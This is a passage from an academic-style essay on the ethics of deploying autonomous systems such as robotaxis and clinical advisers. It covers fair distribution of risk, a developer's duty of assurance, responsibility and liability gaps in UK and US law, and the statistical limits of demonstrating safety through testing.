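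Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions and asks what can override it. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever it brings greater benefits to anyone, because it lets some people benefit from endangering others. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict. That rule would stop all traffic, because people gain nothing from most individual strangers' driving.

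Hansson finds a better justification in reciprocity. If drivers may all expose one another to the same danger, everyone can be better off. He then extends this to exchanges of different risks. A person may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while somebody far away lives beside the factory that makes the things she does use. But a society could satisfy this wider rule by giving dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds fairness to his final criterion, which is that a risk must be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

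Two drivers impose risks on each other. A company's robotaxis also impose risks on a woman who walks everywhere and will never ride in one, but she imposes no comparable risk on the company. She may still benefit if the robotaxis replace drunk drivers on her street. If they make walking more dangerous, the company has to show that she receives other benefits and that her share is fair.

The criterion is vague about how much to include in the "system". A company can more easily claim that nearly everyone benefits if it counts all of modern technology than if it counts only the streets of Torrance. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail. Even so, it requires a company to justify exposing this particular woman to the risk, rather than rely on a good overall outcome alone.

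She cannot assess those reasons without knowing how the car behaves. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, suggest that in some fields, such as cars, an explanation of the machine's ethical behaviour should be part of its certification. Publishing this explanation would let people object before the cars arrived, though it would not amount to consent.

### Moving risk from one road user to another

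Menon and Alexander hold that shifting risk from some people to others needs explicit justification even when the total risk falls. They imagine a car that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Compulsory vaccination similarly lowers overall mortality but harms a small number of vulnerable people.

The same 3,200 deaths can fall on people in very different ways. Suppose that 700 of the original 4,000 were pedestrians.

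| | Pedestrians | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 700 | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| Same percentage improvement for all | 560 | 2,640 | 3,200 |
| Priority to pedestrians | 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Risk moved onto pedestrians | 1,000 | 2,200 | 3,200 |

All three machines have the same positive risk balance. The first is close to what Menon and Alexander call fairness in improvement, in which everybody gains and the proportions stay much as they were under human driving. The second is closer to fairness in outcome, in which developers concentrate on the gravest risks, and both are defensible. The third kills 300 more pedestrians a year than human drivers did, and they have little of the protection that a car gives its occupants. Koopman and Widen describe a more extreme version, in which total deaths halve and pedestrian deaths double. They conclude that safety should mean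 meeting a set of constraints, including but not limited to a limit on total risk.

With 300 deaths a year among 340 million people, the third machine's extra risk to each person is about one in 14,000 over an 80-year life. A defender of the machine might call the risk tiny because it is only about one in 1.1 million a year. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for when a risk of death is too small to worry about are one in 100,000 and one in a million.

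Developers can shift risk in this way without intending to. Most motion-planning software calculates risk from the car's point of view, or assumes that the risk is the same for everyone. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that lowering the risk the car calculates therefore does not necessarily lower the risk to each road user. When a car moves over in its lane to stay clear of a lorry, it may come closer to a cyclist. Uber's choice of a one-second braking pause in Tempe also shifted risk. The pause spared the people in and behind the car some violent stops, but increased the danger to anyone who really was in the road.

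The risks may also fall unevenly across a city. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were around the Tenderloin, a small and very disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but they note that the district is among the busiest in the country for emergency calls, which probably accounts for part of the cluster. In the terms of *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023), the distribution is unjust if one group gets the benefits and another bears the risks. Whether that is true in the Tenderloin depends partly on how many of its residents use the cars.

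*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats braking, following distance and the way a car passes cyclists as moral choices that matter more than rare dilemmas, because they distribute risk on every trip. Discussions of such choices often turn to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. This captures little of what a developer decides, because its outcomes are certain and the emergency has already happened. On the road, outcomes are uncertain, and a car can often prevent the emergency by slowing down earlier.

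### Clifford's shipowner

All the tests so far concern how much risk there is and who bears it. A company also has to know whether its car passes them. The mathematician and philosopher William Kingdon Clifford made the classic case for requiring such knowledge in his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877).

In Clifford's example, a shipowner is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. People have suggested to him that she may not be seaworthy, and he thinks about paying for an overhaul. But he talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that she has survived many voyages and storms and will survive this one too. He sincerely believes she is safe when she sails, and he collects the insurance when she sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford holds him guilty of their deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence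 he had.

Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and completes this voyage and many more. In his view the owner is just as guilty, and was only lucky that nobody found him out.

In a similar example from Hansson, an engineer lets a very heavy load cross a bridge without reinforcing the bridge first. The chance of collapse is 50%, but the bridge holds. Most people would still say that she acted wrongly. Her case differs from that of the lucky shipowner in Clifford's second version, because the risk she imposed was plainly unacceptable. His ship was sound, so the risk may have been acceptable. Only his grounds for believing the ship safe were defective, so his case is the better test of whether grounds matter in themselves.

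### From the shipowner to a duty of assurance

The argument from Clifford's case to a duty on developers has five premises.

1. The shipowner acts wrongly even if the ship is sound and arrives.
2. What makes his action wrong is that he exposes people to possible disaster without good grounds for believing the risk acceptable.
3. Anyone else who does the same acts wrongly too.
4. A company that deploys an autonomous system in a safety-critical role exposes people to possible death or injury.
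5. Good grounds for believing such a risk acceptable consist of argument and evidence that harm will occur no more often than an acceptable rate.

The company therefore has a duty of assurance, meaning it must have that argument and evidence before it deploys the system.

Someone who judges actions only by their actual results will reject the first premise. Hansson replies that this view gives no guidance, since nobody knows the results when deciding. A consequentialist can avoid this problem by judging actions by the outcomes one should expect given the evidence, and can then agree that the owner acted wrongly.

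Clifford's owner suppressed his doubts, and this self-deception makes him worse, but it is not needed for the fault. An owner who has no doubts because he has never asked about the condition of his ships does not deceive himself. He still seems to wrong the emigrants, because anyone who sends people to sea should find out whether the ship is fit. This counts against a rival explanation of the second premise, on which the fault is self-deception and a company that honestly never doubted its software would be innocent.

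The third premise should be read as requiring more evidence when a person could do more harm, since nobody prepares a formal argument before cycling to the shops. Hansson gives the example of checking a revolver carefully and saying he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. A company whose software will control thousands of cars needs much stronger evidence than a cyclist does, because one mistake may be repeated in every car.

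The fourth premise is hard to dispute for cars and weapons, but the fifth leaves a large question open. Someone who favours relying on learning alone can accept the whole argument and say that good training and test results are the required evidence. Clifford's story only partly answers this. The owner's record of safe voyages was real evidence, but the ship had aged and he had particular reasons for doubt. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* raises a similar worry that a software update to cars can introduce a major safety problem after a company has achieved a positive risk balance. The argument therefore supports a duty of assurance, but whether the assurance must be complementary depends on how much testing can show.

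### Does a lucky deployment wrong anyone?

Suppose a company releases a car with hardly any checks, and the car turns out to be as safe as a competitor's well-assured car and hurts nobody. One could say that the company is reckless and deserves blame but has wronged nobody, because its car put people on the street in no more danger than the competitor's would have.

The low danger played no part in the company's reasons for deploying the car, so the company risked pedestrians' lives and was lucky that the car was safe. If a pedestrian had asked in advance why she should accept the car on her street, the company could not have answered. On Hansson's account, exposing someone to a risk requires sufficient reasons for exposing that person, and the company failed this requirement because it never looked for such reasons. Given what was known at the time, the pedestrian would also have had good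 reason to prefer the competitor's car.

So the deployment does wrong her, although much less seriously than one that injures her. She has no injury to be compensated for, but she may fairly demand that the company stop until it has done the checks. A regulator may make the same demand without waiting for a crash.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that human drivers go on killing people while automated cars are held back for checks. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with one of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

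*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that RAND examined. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American mileage after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of mileage in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

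If those figures are even roughly right, demanding more assurance could cause more deaths than most design faults. However, the figures depend on inputs that the modellers chose. According to the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), these include the growth of traffic, the safety of ordinary cars, the speed of adoption, the initial safety of automated cars and how it changes over time, and whether owners can upgrade older vehicles. The model takes these as given and calculates what follows from them. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the peer-reviewed report.

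One important assumption is that self-driving cars improve much faster once they are widely used, because the software learns from miles driven. Experience so far has not supported this very well. Waymo's reported drop in serious-injury crashes, which Fung, Kilander and Shannon cite in *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), came while its fleets were confined to a few cities. Mass adoption may bring further gains, but large gains were apparently possible without it.

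A more basic reply is that Kalra and Groves compare levels of safety that they take as known. They argue against banning a car that is 10% safer than human drivers, but this does not justify releasing a car whose safety nobody has established. Kalra recognises the gap and asks how anyone can know, before the cars are widely used, that they have reached a given level of safety. Assurance requires evidence in proportion to what could go wrong, not certainty.

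Still, gathering evidence takes time, and sometimes the delay will cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the developers of the machines that replace a tenth of driving see a 60% chance that the machines are 20% safer than human drivers and a 40% chance that they are 20% more dangerous. Another year of work would settle which. If the machines are safer, waiting that year results in 800 additional deaths, so the expected toll of waiting is 480. If they are more dangerous, immediate release results in 800 additional deaths every year until someone withdraws them, an expected toll of 320 a year. Waiting is therefore better if the mistake would take more than 18 months to discover and correct.

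A fleet that size would produce thousands of deaths a year, enough to reveal the mistake fairly quickly, so the arithmetic might favour immediate release. But new machines start in small fleets, which might take many years to reveal it, and then the arithmetic favours waiting. Kalra and Groves could answer that a late start postpones everything that follows, which is how they arrive at 26,000 lives a year. That answer is strong when the checks delay the whole programme, but weaker when developers can do them during supervised testing, which has to happen anyway.

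Releasing a car too early can also cause delay. Kalra warns that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her and then dragged her underneath it as it pulled over. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. The rest of the industry carried on, so the backlash was narrower than the one Kalra warned of. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, see the opposite danger, that low tolerance for machine-caused accidents may keep out systems that would greatly reduce the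 risks.

The distribution of risk over time also matters. Someone killed by an immature autonomous car this year does not benefit from the lives its successors save in 2060. Menon and Alexander would allow a developer to accept a higher risk now in exchange for a lower one later, but only with an explicit justification and as an adjustment to another way of distributing risk.

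## Who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm

Learned components complicate both moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame for a harm, and legal liability, which concerns who has to pay for it or faces punishment. A manufacturer can be liable without deserving blame, since it may have to compensate the victim of a defect that no reasonable care would have prevented.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which blame seems due, but no person meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. His argument has four premises.

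1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither control nor predict its behaviour well enough.
3. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
4. Nobody else had more control or foresight than the makers and operators.

It follows that nobody deserves blame for the harm. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) retells one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually settle into an efficient pattern, but it cannot predict what they will do in a given situation.

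Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and drew a stronger conclusion. He held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. The weapon's designers may have warned its users that it could attack the wrong target. The commander's orders influence what it attacks but do not determine it, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon is wrong if nobody is responsible.

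### Five things that can go missing

Matthias's argument is about blame, but people also want explanations, prevention and compensation. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. Burton and colleagues identify a separate liability gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
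| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government that bases decisions on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | Engineers who consider only a system's technical benefits |
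| Liability | Someone who must compensate the victim | A machine that replaces an employee and injures a passer-by |

Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations have long caused harm that seems to be no single member's fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. An automated car involves even more people and organisations, including the carmaker, its software suppliers, the people whose driving supplied the data, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

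### Control and foresight

The first premise goes back to Aristotle, and most participants in the debate accept some version of it. Burton and colleagues add that ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence.

*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) supports the second premise by comparing learning machines with conventional ones. Engineers list the ways a conventional product could cause harm, add safety functions and test one copy. Because the thousandth copy will behave like the first, they have substantial control over the whole fleet. But if each copy continues to learn after delivery, the copies start to behave differently, and engineers may be unable to tell a design mistake from something a copy learned later.

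That applies only to machines that keep learning in use. A developer can instead freeze the network's parameters after training and install the same version in every car. The network may still behave in ways its developers did not expect, but they decide when it changes, and what they find out about one copy applies to the rest.

The second premise also requires too much foresight. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground cannot predict which child will pick it up, but she is still to blame if a child is shot, because she could foresee that kind of harm and could easily have prevented it. Likewise, the developers of a pedestrian detector cannot predict which pedestrians it will miss, but they can foresee that it will miss some and can limit the harm when it does.

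Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reject the gap for a related reason in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame, for how they built or approved the machine rather than for what it did at a particular moment. Some of Sparrow's critics treat military commanders similarly, according to *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024). A commander who knows that a weapon may pick the wrong target can be to blame for sending it anyway.

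Champagne objects that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent does, any more than parents can control their adult children. By autonomy he means something like free will, which he accepts a robot lacks if its manufacturer had some input into the particular deed. No robotaxi has this kind of autonomy. Even if a machine did have it, Champagne says, people could refuse to release it or demand that those who release it answer for it. Releasing the machine is an act under human control, so this brings back much of the human responsibility that his argument was meant to rule out.

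### Blaming the machine, or volunteering for blame

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a technological responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machine. People can criticise and correct a robot's behaviour and take the robot out of service, but this is closer to repair than to blame. It offers little to a bereaved family, who want somebody to recognise that their relative's death mattered.

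Another proposal, from Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, is that a person could accept blame in advance for whatever a machine does. This could give victims someone to turn to and would give that person a strong reason to check the machine first, but it does not make her deserve the blame. A company might also give the job to an employee with no power to delay a release, who would then be in much the same position as Uber's operator in Tempe.

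In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener disputes the fourth premise, arguing that responsibility is abundant rather than missing. He holds that many people may be responsible for the same harm, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many. This fits the automated car better than Matthias's view does, since most of the many people who contributed to the car could have done something to make it safer. But the victim's family may be no better off if each contributor can blame the others.

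### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs allows that gaps may sometimes occur but sees little reason to worry about them. In the passages that Champagne quotes, Königs says a gap can plausibly arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Careless manufacturers would still deserve blame, so they would have a reason to take care.

Champagne replies that Königs contradicts himself by accepting that a responsibility gap exists while denying that it is a problem. He argues that responsibility is good and a gap is the lack of it, so a responsibility gap must be bad, just as a calamity must be bad for somebody. He adds that Königs could not have taken this position if Matthias had called the gap the "responsibility problem".

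This shows less than Champagne thinks, because Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that nobody is to blame for certain deaths. Nobody is to blame when lightning kills people either, and although those deaths are terrible, the lack of a culprit does not make them worse. Champagne answers that people make robots but not hurricanes, so somebody must be responsible for the harm robots do. But if somebody chose to release a dangerous robot, that person may be to blame, and then there is no gap.

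Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give more practical reasons for concern. If the people who design and run a system can regularly excuse themselves, they have less incentive to make it safe. Victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. These effects can occur just as easily without a true responsibility gap, when someone was careless but outsiders cannot prove it.

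Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is difficult to identify who is to blame. A control misalignment exists when control is not distributed as it should be. The second concept develops his earlier work with Hindriks, in which a "control gap" exists when a machine's risk is higher than is morally acceptable. A self-driving car with a control gap has causal control, because its outputs move the steering wheel, but its steering does not respond as it should to reasons such as a child in the road.

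The two concepts call for different remedies. Better records and investigations can help identify who is to blame, but they don't protect the next pedestrian if the car is still too dangerous. For control gaps, *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) suggests four remedies: machines with moral agency, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. Machines with moral agency are a distant prospect, so a developer preparing a release today has to rely mostly on the other three.

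Replacing the old concept also has a drawback. A machine whose risk is acceptable will still occasionally kill someone, and if everyone involved took proper care, there is no control gap and no culprit. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call such a death blameless, which seems right, although the family is still owed an explanation and, arguably, compensation.

### A doctor follows advice she cannot check

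Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. About 20% of the intensive-care patients it is meant for die within 90 days. Doctors raise these patients' low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but they disagree about the right balance. The system uses 48 measurements to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends one of five dose levels for each treatment. It generally recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than patients received.

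Doctors would find it very hard to check this advice. The best test would be to follow the recommendations for some patients and compare the results with ordinary care, but that could seriously harm patients if the advice is bad. The developers relied instead on records of past treatment. To make the comparison, they had to assume that doctors had acted only on each patient's current recorded state, ignoring the patient's history and anything they saw at the bedside. A doctor using the system can form her own opinion first, which makes the advice less useful, or she can take it on trust.

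Suppose an autonomous system recommends more fluid for a patient who already has too much, because the electronic record does not capture everything a doctor can see. The doctor follows the advice without examining him, and he dies. She is at least partly to blame. The developer and the hospital are too, if they could foresee that busy doctors would stop questioning the system and did nothing about it.

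In a second case, the doctor examines the patient carefully and finds no reason to reject a high dose of vasopressor. She gives it and the patient dies. On Matthias's argument, there may be nobody to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would look at earlier decisions. If the hospital let doctors rely on advice that nobody had adequately tested, it exposed patients to a risk it could not justify and is indirectly to blame. If good trials had supported the advice and the hospital was monitoring the results, the death may be as blameless as a rare reaction to a well-tested drug. Königs could agree with both verdicts.

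Finding out what happened may be harder than deciding who would be to blame. In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of every 100 patients die under ordinary care and 22 die when doctors follow the system's advice. If the advice saves none of the patients who would otherwise have died, it caused two of the 22 deaths, but nobody can tell which two. The chance that it caused any particular death is about 9%. The hospital can detect the increase if it compares enough patients, and it is at fault if it never does. But a particular family may never learn whether the system caused their relative's death. The doctor can also explain why she trusted the system but not why it recommended a particular dose, which leaves a moral accountability gap.

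### Who pays

If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, English law lets the victim sue the driver for negligence. The employer is also liable, even if it did nothing wrong, under a rule called vicarious liability. A machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so an employer that replaces the driver with a machine has no vicarious liability for what the machine does. Burton and colleagues identify this as the source of the liability gap, which gives companies an incentive to replace people with machines even when the machines are more dangerous.

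The victim can still sue the company for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining the machine, but a company that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely have been careless. She can also sue the manufacturer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 she does not have to prove carelessness, only that a defect in the product caused the damage. Burton and colleagues doubted in 2019 that the Act covered software supplied without a physical medium. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, or if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed producers to discover it. Both defences could help the maker of a learned component.

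The sepsis patient's family would have similar trouble. If the doctor reasonably relied on the system, she was not negligent, even if a human colleague would have been negligent to give the same advice. The family would ordinarily also have to show that the advice probably caused the death, and a 9% chance is far too low.

Burton and colleagues propose a new statutory form of vicarious liability, which would treat the machine as a person only to hold its user liable. They want the law to be "tech neutral", favouring neither machines nor employees when both pose the same risk. This would remove the legal advantage of replacing the delivery driver with a machine. It would not help the family in the sepsis case, who would still have to prove what caused the death.

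### Britain's rules for automated vehicles

Britain has filled the liability gap for cars with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Burton and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution because it does not cover people harmed by other autonomous systems.

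The insurer's automatic liability may not cover London's first robotaxis. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers on 3 September 2026 with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. A legal route to driverless taxis had existed since May, but the service did not use it (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) suggests that automatic liability would appear not to apply, because the safety driver has to monitor the vehicle. A pedestrian hit by one of these cars might therefore have to prove fault or a defect, which she would not have to do if the same car had been driving itself unsupervised.

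The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further, although the government does not plan to have all the regulations ready until late 2027. Ministers must frame the safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. Ministers can license an operator to detect and respond to problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board.

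The Act also protects a person who sits in a position to take control while the car drives itself. Under Part 2, she commits no offence through the way it drives. She loses this protection if the car asks her to take over and the time allowed runs out, unless the car then fails to handle her lack of response safely. Safety drivers like those in Tempe and London would not be protected, because a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

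If a self-driving car drives in a way that would be careless for a human, there may be no driver to prosecute. Parliament has therefore accepted that some bad driving will have no culprit, but ministers can suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, and an insurer will compensate the victim.

### The Tesla verdict

American courts have had to assign responsibility without such a scheme. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot driver assistance on, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car crossed a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

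In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to a July 2026 report by the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技). The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

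Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is still pending. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash. The victims' side argues that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

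The jury's division of responsibility resembles the indirect blame that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp describe. The case against Tesla is about how it designed and presented Autopilot, and does not depend on whether Tesla could have predicted what McGee's car would do at that junction. But Autopilot only assists a driver, so the jury had an obvious person to hold mainly responsible. It would not have had one if the driver's seat had been empty. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash.

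The two sides also disagree about incentives. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Both effects are possible, and one verdict under appeal cannot show which is larger.

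### What a record of foresight changes

Assurance requires a developer to look for hazards and record what it finds. Suppose the developer of a sepsis adviser records, before any hospital uses the system, that it may recommend fluid for a patient who already has too much. The developer can no longer claim that it did not foresee this harm. It also has some control, because it can cap the recommended dose or require the doctor to examine the patient first. If the developer does neither and a patient dies from the extra fluid, it meets both of Matthias's conditions for blame.

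The developer may have been responsible even without the record, since it should have looked for such an obvious hazard. In that case the record makes the responsibility easier to prove, which narrows Veluwenkamp's epistemic gap. Assurance does more for hazards that only a thorough search would reveal, because the search gives the developer foresight it would otherwise lack. Assurance cannot provide foresight of hazards that no reasonable search would have found.

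A record does little to restore responsibility if the people who make it have no power to act on it. An engineer who reports a hazard to a manager who ignores it can foresee the harm but has no control over it. Burton and colleagues therefore want a safety case to show how responsibility is divided between the manufacturer, the operator and the user. They also suggest that engineers, lawyers and people who know the setting discuss difficult situations during design, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. Participants would revise their judgements and principles until the two were consistent. The car's behaviour would then better reflect what people had decided, though Burton and colleagues accept that this does not settle responsibility for events after the design is finished.

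Records can also help a company defend itself against claims from people its system has injured. Burton and colleagues note that meeting official standards is generally evidence that a manufacturer was not negligent. Good assurance may therefore make it harder for an injured person to win compensation where she must prove fault. This is a reason to make compensation independent of fault, as the 2018 Act does for self-driving cars.

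A company may also prefer not to write hazards down, in case the document is later used in court. The 2024 Act discourages this by making it a crime to give ministers false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information they have required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have shown to be more likely. A senior manager who consents to the basic offence also commits it. So does anyone the company has nominated as responsible for the information, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent the offence.

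A company that never investigated a hazard has no findings to withhold, but it can still commit the offence by giving ministers a misleading account of how safe its cars are, even if it believed the account. To defend itself, it would have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, which would be difficult if it had never investigated the hazard.

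## How far testing and road mileage can show that a system is safe

The simplest way for a developer to meet its duty of assurance is to run the system for a long time and count the failures. This works well for frequent failures. But deaths are rare even when people drive, so an autonomous car can cover a great many miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### How many miles without a failure

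Suppose that failures happen at random at a constant rate of r per mile, and that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. If a car's true rate is r or worse, it has at most this chance of a clean record. A tester who wants confidence c that the rate is below r must drive far enough to bring this chance down to 1 − c. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − c and solving for n gives

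n = −ln(1 − c) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/r miles without a failure.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The rate has since risen and fallen back. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates it at 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles, but the second half of the year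 is usually deadlier.

The table applies the formula to several claims. The first two rows use Waymo's estimates of how often human drivers crash in its cities.

| Claim to be shown at 95% confidence | Failure-free exposure needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers (3.77 per million miles) | 0.8 million miles |
| Fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (0.21 per million miles) | 14 million miles |
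| Fewer deaths (1.10 per 100 million miles) | 272 million miles |
| A tenth as many deaths | 2.7 billion miles |
| At most one catastrophic aircraft failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

These distances are minimums, because even a safe car can have a fatal crash by chance. A car 20% safer than human drivers has a 9% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death. Even a car ten times safer than human drivers would have a death within that distance about a quarter of the time. After one death, the tester needs about 431 million miles in total to support the same claim.

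The last row comes from commercial aviation, where regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of about one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take a thousand aircraft about 340 years of continuous flight.

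Two papers established this limit on testing in 1993: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Both are about conventional software, so the limit is not specific to machine learning.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, besides testing for long enough, testers must draw their tests at random from the conditions the system will actually face and have a reliable way to tell whether it passed each one. They must also have reason to think that the future will resemble the test period. These requirements are hard to satisfy even for a modest target such as one failure in a thousand uses.

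### What knowledge of the design adds

The 95% in the formula means that a car exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular car is safe. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate before testing) and updates it with the test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that people base decisions on both kinds of confidence, although the two have very different meanings.

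Suppose testers know nothing about a system and treat every failure rate as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another m hours without one is n/(n + m). That is 50% for another n hours and 9% for another 10n hours.

Engineers who understand a design can do much better. They may have checked every line of a program against its specification and have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no faults. If they are right, it will never fail. If they are wrong, it has some unknown failure rate λ. After n failure-free hours, the probability of m more is

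[0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ(n+m))] / [0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn)]

Conservative Bayesian inference assumes that the unknown failure rate λ has the value that makes this probability lowest. When m is 10n, that value is about one failure in 4n hours. Failures at this rate would probably not show up in the test but would probably appear in the next 10n hours. Even then, given this prior confidence, the system has a 96% chance of running for another 10n hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that n hours without failure can support a claim about the next 10n hours.

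Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' confidence before any testing. If they had been only 50% confident that the program was free of faults, the same failure-free record would give a 60% chance of surviving the next 10n hours. So the method depends heavily on whether the engineers can justify their initial confidence.

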